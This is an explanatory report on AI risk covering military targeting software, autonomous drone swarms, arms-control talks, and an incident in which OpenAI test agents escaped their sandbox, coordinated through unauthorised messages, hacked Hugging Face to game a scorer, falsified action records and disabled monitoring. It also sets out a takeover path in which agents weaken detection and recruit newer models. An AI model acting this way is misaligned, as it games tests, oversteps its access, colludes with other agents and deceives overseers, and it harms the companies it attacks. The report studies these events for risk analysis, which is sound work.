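On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from about 150 to 175. The military had reportedly meant to hit a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school.

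GZERO Media pointed out that members of Congress were at first asking about Maven without evidence that the military had used it for this strike. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. The review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

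These accounts are compatible. A human could have approved a target that Maven recommended based on an old record. Analysts without AI might have made the same mistake, since they would have started from the same record. But if they had spent hours on each target, they would have had more chances to look at a recent picture and notice a school.

### Can better targeting spare civilians?

According to The Conversation, supporters of military AI argue that it reduces casualties by making attacks more accurate. Software can watch more of an area than a few analysts, and it does not get tired or want revenge. With better information about who is in a building, a commander can use a smaller bomb, wait until a family has left or call off the attack. Human targeting killed many civilians long before AI, so a fair test compares an AI-assisted army with the same army without AI, not with a perfect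 one.

The argument works only if armies use the technology to be more careful with each target. Suppose software cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 10 to 5 per cent, but the army carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. Wrong strikes then rise from 10 to 50. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that armies currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

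There is little public evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm so far. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the current system, detected a nearby vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle belonged to farm workers on their way home. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Going by Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was deciding that it was a threat, which a better detector would not have prevented.

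In a companion article, *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examines early American use of AI in Somalia and finds that civilian harm increased. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have been the cause. Armies that say AI protects civilians have records that could prove it, including how often their systems were wrong and how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, but they have published very little of this information.

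### Drones and the last few hundred metres

For decades, some weapons have been able to fire without a human deciding on each shot. Warships, for example, carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. These guns protect a small area against objects that are plainly not people, while a drone that searches a town for soldiers has a much harder task.

Both sides in Ukraine use partly autonomous drones. Lee cites a November 2025 Reuters report that Ukrainian and Russian forces had deployed drones with cameras and software that lock onto targets. Anthropic describes how an operator of current Ukrainian models chooses the target and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. This helps because the enemy often jams the radio link near the target. These drones are not fully autonomous weapons, because the operator still decides whom to attack, but the operator may be unable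 to call off the attack once the link is gone.

Letting a drone choose its own targets would take only a small change to the hardware, but the legal change would be large because the drone would then have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have already used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few cases.

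From mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of drones that explode on their targets. The drones would share a memory and continue to coordinate if some were lost. A small language model on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and other software would steer the drone and order the detonation. Anthropic, which banned the accounts it could link to the project, believes the developers were freelancers and not part of the state. They claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

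The developers designed the swarm to choose targets and kill without a human decision, and one of its target categories was "person". They trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage, with the categories "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic's account mentions no category for civilians, and a system without one cannot follow the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but there is no report that it flew.

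Anthropic's tests suggest that such software still has a long way to go. The company asked several models to write code that would guide a simulated drone into a vehicle, and let them improve it after each flight. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80 per cent of launches and one moving at road speed in 47 per cent. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Real battlefields have all of these, and a drone that loses its intended target may hit something else. The test was also easier than fully autonomous targeting, because the target was marked for the models at the start.

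### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They have not decided whether it would be legally binding, which weapons it would forbid, or how much human control the rest would need.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks fall under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction, and that both Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. The United States and Britain have national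 policies that require appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, but a government can change its own policy at any time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined the UN secretary-general in calling for negotiations on binding rules, according to Lee. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting the targets, locations and timing of attacks by the others. These rules would prohibit the Russian swarm but could still allow a warship's defensive guns.

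Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty, and they might stay out of this one too.

Rules on autonomous weapons would probably not restrict Lavender or Maven, because a human formally approves each of their targets. Such rules might even give armies a reason to keep a person in the process who does little more than press a button. To prevent that, the rules would have to specify what the person must know and the minimum time they must be given to decide.

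### The five questions

States are the main users of these systems, and they aim to win. They care about retaliation, allies and voters, but they have less to fear from courts than criminals do. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

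AI mainly increases the speed and volume of attacks. Armies used to have too few analysts to find targets for all their bombs, and software has largely removed that limit. Autonomous drones could similarly remove the limit set by the number of operators, since one person could launch many more drones than one person could steer.

The supply of weapons, the enemy's defences and commanders' restraint still limit the harm. Unlike a power-seeking AI system, a faulty targeting system does not resist correction, and officers can stop using it. The worst outcomes would come from the war itself, above all if it escalated to nuclear weapons.

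A strike on a school is hard to hide, but its cause can stay secret for years. Relatives and journalists can count the dead, while the army keeps the data, the targeting software's recommendation and the record of who approved the strike. The army can learn from the failure without telling anyone, but then outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Governments and commanders can do most to prevent this harm. They can set stricter thresholds, check old records before using them, and strike no more targets than their staff can properly review. Frontier developers have some influence when an army depends on their models. They can ban private weapons makers from using their models, but this may only slow the makers down. One user in China built software with Anthropic's models to rank air defences for attack, and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The same user was also running another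 model on a private network, where Anthropic could not switch it off.

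## When an AI system is itself the hacker

In the cyberattacks and military strikes described so far, people decided what to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. For about a week, Hugging Face could not tell whether a human had ordered the attack. Hacking and loss of control are harder to distinguish in this case than in any other.

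### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* explains that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so it could measure its models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment, without access to the internet or to agents working on other tasks.

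Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and they found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat. Training may have encouraged this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training for succeeding by methods it never intended.

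OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, so that they could make it accept their answers as legitimate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility, it said the models had broken in to get the answers, which was wrong, or at least incomplete. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

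| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage and later rebuilds the affected system, but the managers in charge do not know how much the agents are communicating |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents have restored contact with each other |
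| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks the last of them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI leads staff to a separate intrusion by agents into the company's own systems |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents and says so publicly |

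OpenAI had given tasks to tens of thousands of agents, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Others refused. One agent wrote that what its peers were doing was "clearly unethical". Another agent noted that the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". On 12 July most of the agents, including those coordinating the rest, stopped at the same moment, and nobody knows why.

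The known damage was small. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or data. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, referred to "the attacker's agents" as if they belonged to an outside adversary. The company did not know whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open model that had none. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and the FBI knew of it well before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) discussed the breach alongside the tools that criminals and foreign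 governments were developing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*), but he could not tell from this whether a person had given the agent orders.

This was a brief and local loss of control. OpenAI could stop the tests and began to do so on the day of the alarm, but until then it did not know there was a problem. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Its agents also took data from Australian government websites, which suggests that the Australian intrusion reported in September was a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

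### Had the agents gone rogue?

Many headlines described the agents as "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that this was wrong. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He thought hacking another company was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task, but he did not think the model had developed malicious goals.

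The two men disagree less than it seems, since neither believes the agents meant harm for its own sake. The reports published in August mostly support Hobbhahn. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task and then continued it, which is hard to describe as simply following instructions.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents, so it is still unclear exactly what those instructions were. The set-up clearly mattered, since in later tests OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Even so, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can still expect to see some rare behaviour.

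Woodward told Scientific American that it was "probably slightly reckless in some ways" for OpenAI to let the agents get that far, and Hobbhahn said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

### From a test to a botnet, or to a takeover

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) considers a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI kept getting more powerful without the necessary safeguards. The initial damage would still be below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and people could in principle recover from it.

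Amodei gives no calculation for the damage or the dates. He also doesn't explain why a swarm would take over so many computers. The July agents attacked systems that seemed likely to help with their test. A later swarm might hijack others for their computing power, or to make itself harder to shut down, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Defenders will have better models by then too. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intruders and got rid of them within three days, but a hospital or a small bank might take much longer.

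Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, wrote in late August that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far AI behaviour had moved, not saying that takeover had a 50 per cent chance of happening.

In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, using the company's own computers. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as the company develops them. Meanwhile the company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents in effect control both the company and the design of future models. If governments and armies have also come to depend on those models, the agents could then seize power by force. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting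 a takeover by then.

| What would have to happen | Amodei's botnet | Cotra's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become more capable | Yes | Yes |
| Agents escape human control again | Yes | Yes |
| Agents keep a shared aim for a long time, beyond any one task | Not if they spread quickly | Yes |
| Agents hide from people as well as from an automatic scorer | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Newer models join them | No | Yes |
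| The company hands most of its work to AI | No | Yes |
| Governments and armies depend on that AI | No | Yes |

Cotra's path therefore needs about five more assumptions than Amodei's. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent, or 33 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrations, and the assumptions are not really independent. Agents that could hide from security staff would also find it easier to recruit newer models, and a company that noticed nothing wrong would have less reason to keep its work in human hands.

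The July evidence that the agents shared a lasting aim is mixed. Some agents put the group's progress ahead of their own test results, but others got in each other's way or acted to stop the transfer of private data. Agents in a separate test used what the group had left behind to take control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters, according to 80,000 Hours. An operation can therefore outlast the agents that started it, even if none of them planned that.

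There is more evidence that agents can hide what they do. In July they tried to falsify the records of their actions, with partial success. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same kind of record. In October, OpenAI said that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An agent might do this just to finish a job, but it is close to the second step on Cotra's path.

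People could stop this chain of events at several points. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Companies, governments and armies would also have to make many separate decisions to hand over their work, and people could refuse or reverse those decisions. Less would have to go wrong for Amodei's forecast to come true than for Cotra's, and the July attack is much better evidence for Amodei's. As of early December, neither his forecast period nor Cotra's six months had ended.

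### Ngo's case against the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes to stop separating misuse from misalignment. He argues that it makes sense to ask whether a person misused an AI system as long as the system is a tool. But a person misuses an agent by telling it to pursue a goal on its own, and after that its actions could look the same as those of an agent that chose the goal itself.

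Ngo adds that much of the technical work is the same. Software that monitors users' requests can also monitor models' behavior. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to betray its developers poses a similar problem to one with a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. A message from one AI system that leads another to misbehave resembles a jailbreak, in which a human gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

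The July attack was a real example of this last similarity, almost two years after the talk. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A human manipulator could have used the same trick. Training agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority would help in both cases.

Ngo also thinks the distinction misleads governments, because the right policy often depends more on who is acting than on this distinction. If the worry is terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, restricting open models may help. If the worry is a government with a weapons programme, that government will have AI anyway, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Misaligned AI also poses very different problems when it runs on one isolated server than when it is deployed throughout a major army.

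He would instead speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. Humans or AI systems might be in charge of such a group, or it might be unclear who is. The students in Changsha come close to this, since they chose the targets but some of their agents kept working while the students were away. If the police had arrested them and the agents had carried on, the operation would have changed from misuse to loss of control, but the victims would have seen no difference.

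The concept fits the July attack less well. No human was part of the swarm, and the agents sought access to computers for a test score, with no sign that they wanted power over people. More importantly, how to prevent the next attack depends on whether a person gave the first instruction. Someone has to find the criminal if one gave the order, but if nobody did, OpenAI has to find out what in its training made its agents behave this way.

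### Krueger's objection to "accident"

A second objection is to the word "accident," which people often use for harm without malice. The AI researcher David Krueger dislikes dividing risks into accidents and misuse because the word suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. In the comments on his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also thinks the split hides structural risk, because it leads people to believe that developers just need to be more careful, when competition gives them reasons to be less careful.

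Several commenters defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" makes it sound as if no one was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes argued that some term has to distinguish disasters the operators wanted from ones they didn't, because newcomers tend to assume that any warning about AI is about evil users. Rob Bensinger would count it as an accident if a would-be dictator built an AI system and lost control of it, because the dictator's plans make no difference if the system doesn't follow them.

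Krueger's complaint applies well to the July attack. "Unintended" describes the attack better than "accidental" and leaves open how much OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, but one of its teams had seen them reach the internet in late May, and the company restarted its tests in July without understanding what had happened. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

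It is harder to say how much competition contributed. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singled the company out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, which it attributed to a mistake by an outside evaluator. But the AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own test. So competition can't be the only cause, and careful engineering still matters. If the whole industry knew about the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

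### Which responses depend on the cause

A victim can do a lot without knowing who attacked it, as Hugging Face did. By the time it announced the breach, the company had repaired the flaws, removed the intruders, replaced the affected credentials and improved its alarms, all of which would have been equally useful against a criminal gang.

Hugging Face also did not need to identify a culprit to investigate the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from hackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers.

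Punishment depends much more on what people knew and intended. The same acts by a human would be a serious crime, but security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that hacking law requires a person to have acted "knowingly". If no one at OpenAI knew about the attack, it would be hard to convict anyone of hacking. Lawyers have instead turned to the company's general conduct. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

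California followed with its own lawsuit on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. It wants a court to order changes and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, but they would be much higher if it counted every person OpenAI had misled. Hugging Face, the victim, is not suing. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), its CEO, Delangue, has instead asked for full records of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power.

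Lawsuits may deter companies, but threatening the agents themselves could backfire. A student hacker who expects to be caught may give up, whereas when the July agents expected the scorer to catch them, they tried to falsify the evidence.

Retraining is the response most specific to an attack that an AI system starts. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. It may be difficult to know whether retraining has worked. Cotra and her colleagues had six days to study the attack and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to sort through the records. They don't believe that this agent deceived them,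 but they cannot confirm it.

OpenAI also paused some of its training and locked away the research model that led the attack. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. These steps can stop an attack by a model that exists only inside the company. They would do little against a gang that already had its own copy of an open model, although a longer pause might delay the gang's next upgrade.

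## How smaller harms could add up to an existential one

A fake video call or a stolen tax database won't end civilisation. People have so far recovered from such harms, which is a large part of the case for treating them separately from an AI takeover. But if fraud, disinformation, hacking and job losses all got worse together, and each made the others harder to deal with, humanity might never recover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, meaning existential risk that builds up from many smaller harms instead of one decisive event.

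*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful test for arguments that smaller harms could add up to an existential one. It divides the path to an existential catastrophe into steps, from the first failure to the failure of recovery, and points out that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. The catastrophe could be extinction, a collapse that survivors can never reverse, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Someone who shows that AI could cause a serious harm, such as a blackout across a continent, still has to explain why nobody could ever restore power.

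### The perfect storm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to disaster. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse. The trigger can be fairly modest, because by then society is too fragile to absorb it. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

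The illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which Kasirzadeh calls the "perfect storm":

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals have hijacked household devices and used them to attack power grids. Small laboratories are using AI to develop more dangerous germs.
3. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and no longer trust institutions.
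4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People who have stopped believing official information are hard to organise, hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

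Most of the links between these steps make sense. A government that nobody believes would struggle to ration food in a blackout, for example. Some of the starting conditions are doubtful, since personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the experiments described earlier. The biggest gap is at the end, where Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be "extremely challenging" and that the collapse might be irreversible, but doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from repairing the grids.

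Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19, and the connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines. Interconnection can explain how a collapse might become global, but not why it would be permanent.

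### Harms that weaken the response

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how the harms would combine. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. In this model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

An invented example illustrates the second claim. Suppose a government can handle 10 serious incidents a month and normally faces 9. If AI-enabled cyberattacks add 2 incidents a month, the government falls behind by 1 a month and has a backlog of 12 after a year. If disinformation and unrest instead cut its capacity from 10 to 8, the backlog after a year is also 12. If both happen, the government faces 11 incidents a month and can handle 8, so the backlog is 36, which is more than the two separate backlogs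 combined (24). This is because the government's spare capacity of 1 incident a month would absorb part of either harm alone, but it can't be used twice when both occur.

Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to respond:

- **Unrest.** Unemployment and inequality could create a group of people who see no way to rise under the existing system and try to overthrow it.
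- **Exhaustion.** One crisis uses up the staff and money needed for the next, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- **Indifference at the top.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may not notice how bad things are or have much reason to act.
- **Confusion.** Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

These are good reasons to think the harms would interact, but the interaction need not last. If the government in the example later raised its capacity to 14 incidents a month, it would clear the backlog of 36 in a year. Bales suggests three ways a bad decade could lead to a permanent loss, and calls all of them speculative. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power. Institutions could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody was in charge. Or a misaligned AI system could take over a society too weak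 to resist.

The last pathway is the most important for comparing takeover with the other threats. Fraud and disinformation could lead to an existential catastrophe without destroying humanity themselves, by disabling the people and institutions that would have stopped a takeover. An AI system would also need less ability to seize power from a divided society that already depended on it. Bales acknowledges that a polycrisis might make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would make up for the weakened institutions. The argument still depends on an AI system that seeks power, so it strengthens Carlsmith's argument but doesn't replace it.

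Bales deliberately considers only how things could go wrong, leaving out possibilities such as AI helping defenders more than hackers. Bales therefore gives reasons to take polycrisis seriously but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Losing influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential harm that involves no blackout or rogue AI. It starts from the question of why governments and economies serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another, easier to overlook, is that governments and economies need people's work.

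In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. States have similar reasons to look after their citizens. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded mainly by oil as evidence of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less need to listen to everyone else.

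If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would shrink. People without wages would have less to spend, and a strike by workers nobody needed would achieve nothing. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and a cautious country would fear falling behind its rivals. Every AI system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost control of where society was going, so technical work on aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent this.

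Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Citizens would therefore have little leverage if the government decided to pay them less.

The result might be fairly comfortable, as in what the paper calls relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Chin models a version of absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces workers until they can't pay for basic needs. Chin suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

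Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50 per cent. The causes of extinction he lists include pollution, resource depletion and war. His estimate is one person's judgement about an unprecedented process, and it is much less cautious than the paper's own claims.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society in which each change reinforces the danger and almost no one organises against it. In real societies, some people object to losing their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile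 workers were. Disempowerment would also probably not arrive everywhere at once, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control of how companies use AI.

This is a strong objection to treating the process as automatic, but it is less reassuring about how the process would end. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states with AI-run police and surveillance could put down protests before they grew. If so, resistance would have to succeed while governments still needed human police officers, and people might not recognise that moment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even within armed forces, small losses of human control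 might go unnoticed until humans had ceded their authority, and that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to look for.

### When people use AI to seize power

The soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders also protect people from a human ruler. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of others to guard buildings, arrest opponents and run ministries. These people can hesitate, leak plans or change sides, and a ruler who treats them badly risks a coup. AI could do much of their work. Surveillance software could identify opponents, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI officials would have no family ties to protesters that might lead them to refuse orders.

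This would be misuse, but it would also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove the regime. The threat therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual categories, AI that escapes control and people who use AI to do harm.

The argument that AI would make a coup easier to carry out and a regime harder to overthrow is convincing because it rests on a specific restraint that rulers face now and a way AI could remove it. It is harder to show that the regime would last forever. Dictatorships have also ended because the ruler died without an agreed successor, the elite split or a foreign army won a war. AI might do little to prevent some of these, and a dictator in one country would still have rivals abroad with AI of their own. Bales argues that extreme concentrations of power could destroy humanity's long-term potential if they lasted, but explains only briefly why we should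 expect them to last, saying that the people in power would use it to keep control.

Measures to prevent one danger could also create another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a possible future in which governments have good reason to expand surveillance to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI, but later use that surveillance for other purposes.

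### War at machine speed

According to the same analysis, AI could make war more dangerous by raising the perceived stakes of competition between great powers, producing weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or leading to automated systems that undermine nuclear deterrence or miscalculate.

AI could make a military crisis more dangerous by speeding it up. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis and each takes a day to answer the other's latest move. Ten moves take ten days, during which diplomats can talk and analysts can check whether a threatening signal was real. If AI helps each side respond in ten minutes, the same ten moves take less than two hours. Even if neither government wants a faster crisis, each may speed up for fear of being slower than the other.

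A false alarm in September 1983 shows why a pause before responding can matter. A Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI system might have made the same judgement, or might never have raised the alarm. But automation bias and a shorter deadline could make an officer less willing to overrule a very reliable system on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

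Nuclear-armed states have publicly favoured keeping AI out of the decision to launch. That position doesn't cover software that interprets warnings or recommends a response, which could influence the decision even if a human formally makes it. RAND researchers have described six ways AI could cause the next big war, but they think it probably won't.

A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity. AI mainly raises the chance of a war that was already possible. Whether the survivors could recover depends on the bombs, the climate and the harvests, and has little to do with how the war began.

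### Could anything kill everyone?

RAND examined this question in a 2025 study, which its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction if anyone survived. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

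| Route | RAND's judgement | Main obstacle to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Would most likely not cause extinction | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland |
| Pandemic | Plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | Would not cause extinction | People could move, even to the poles |
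| Release of far stronger greenhouse gases | Could leave nowhere habitable | Someone would have to produce a few hundred megatons without being stopped |

Even an enormous catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million, and it would have to reach people on remote islands and anyone who had isolated themselves.

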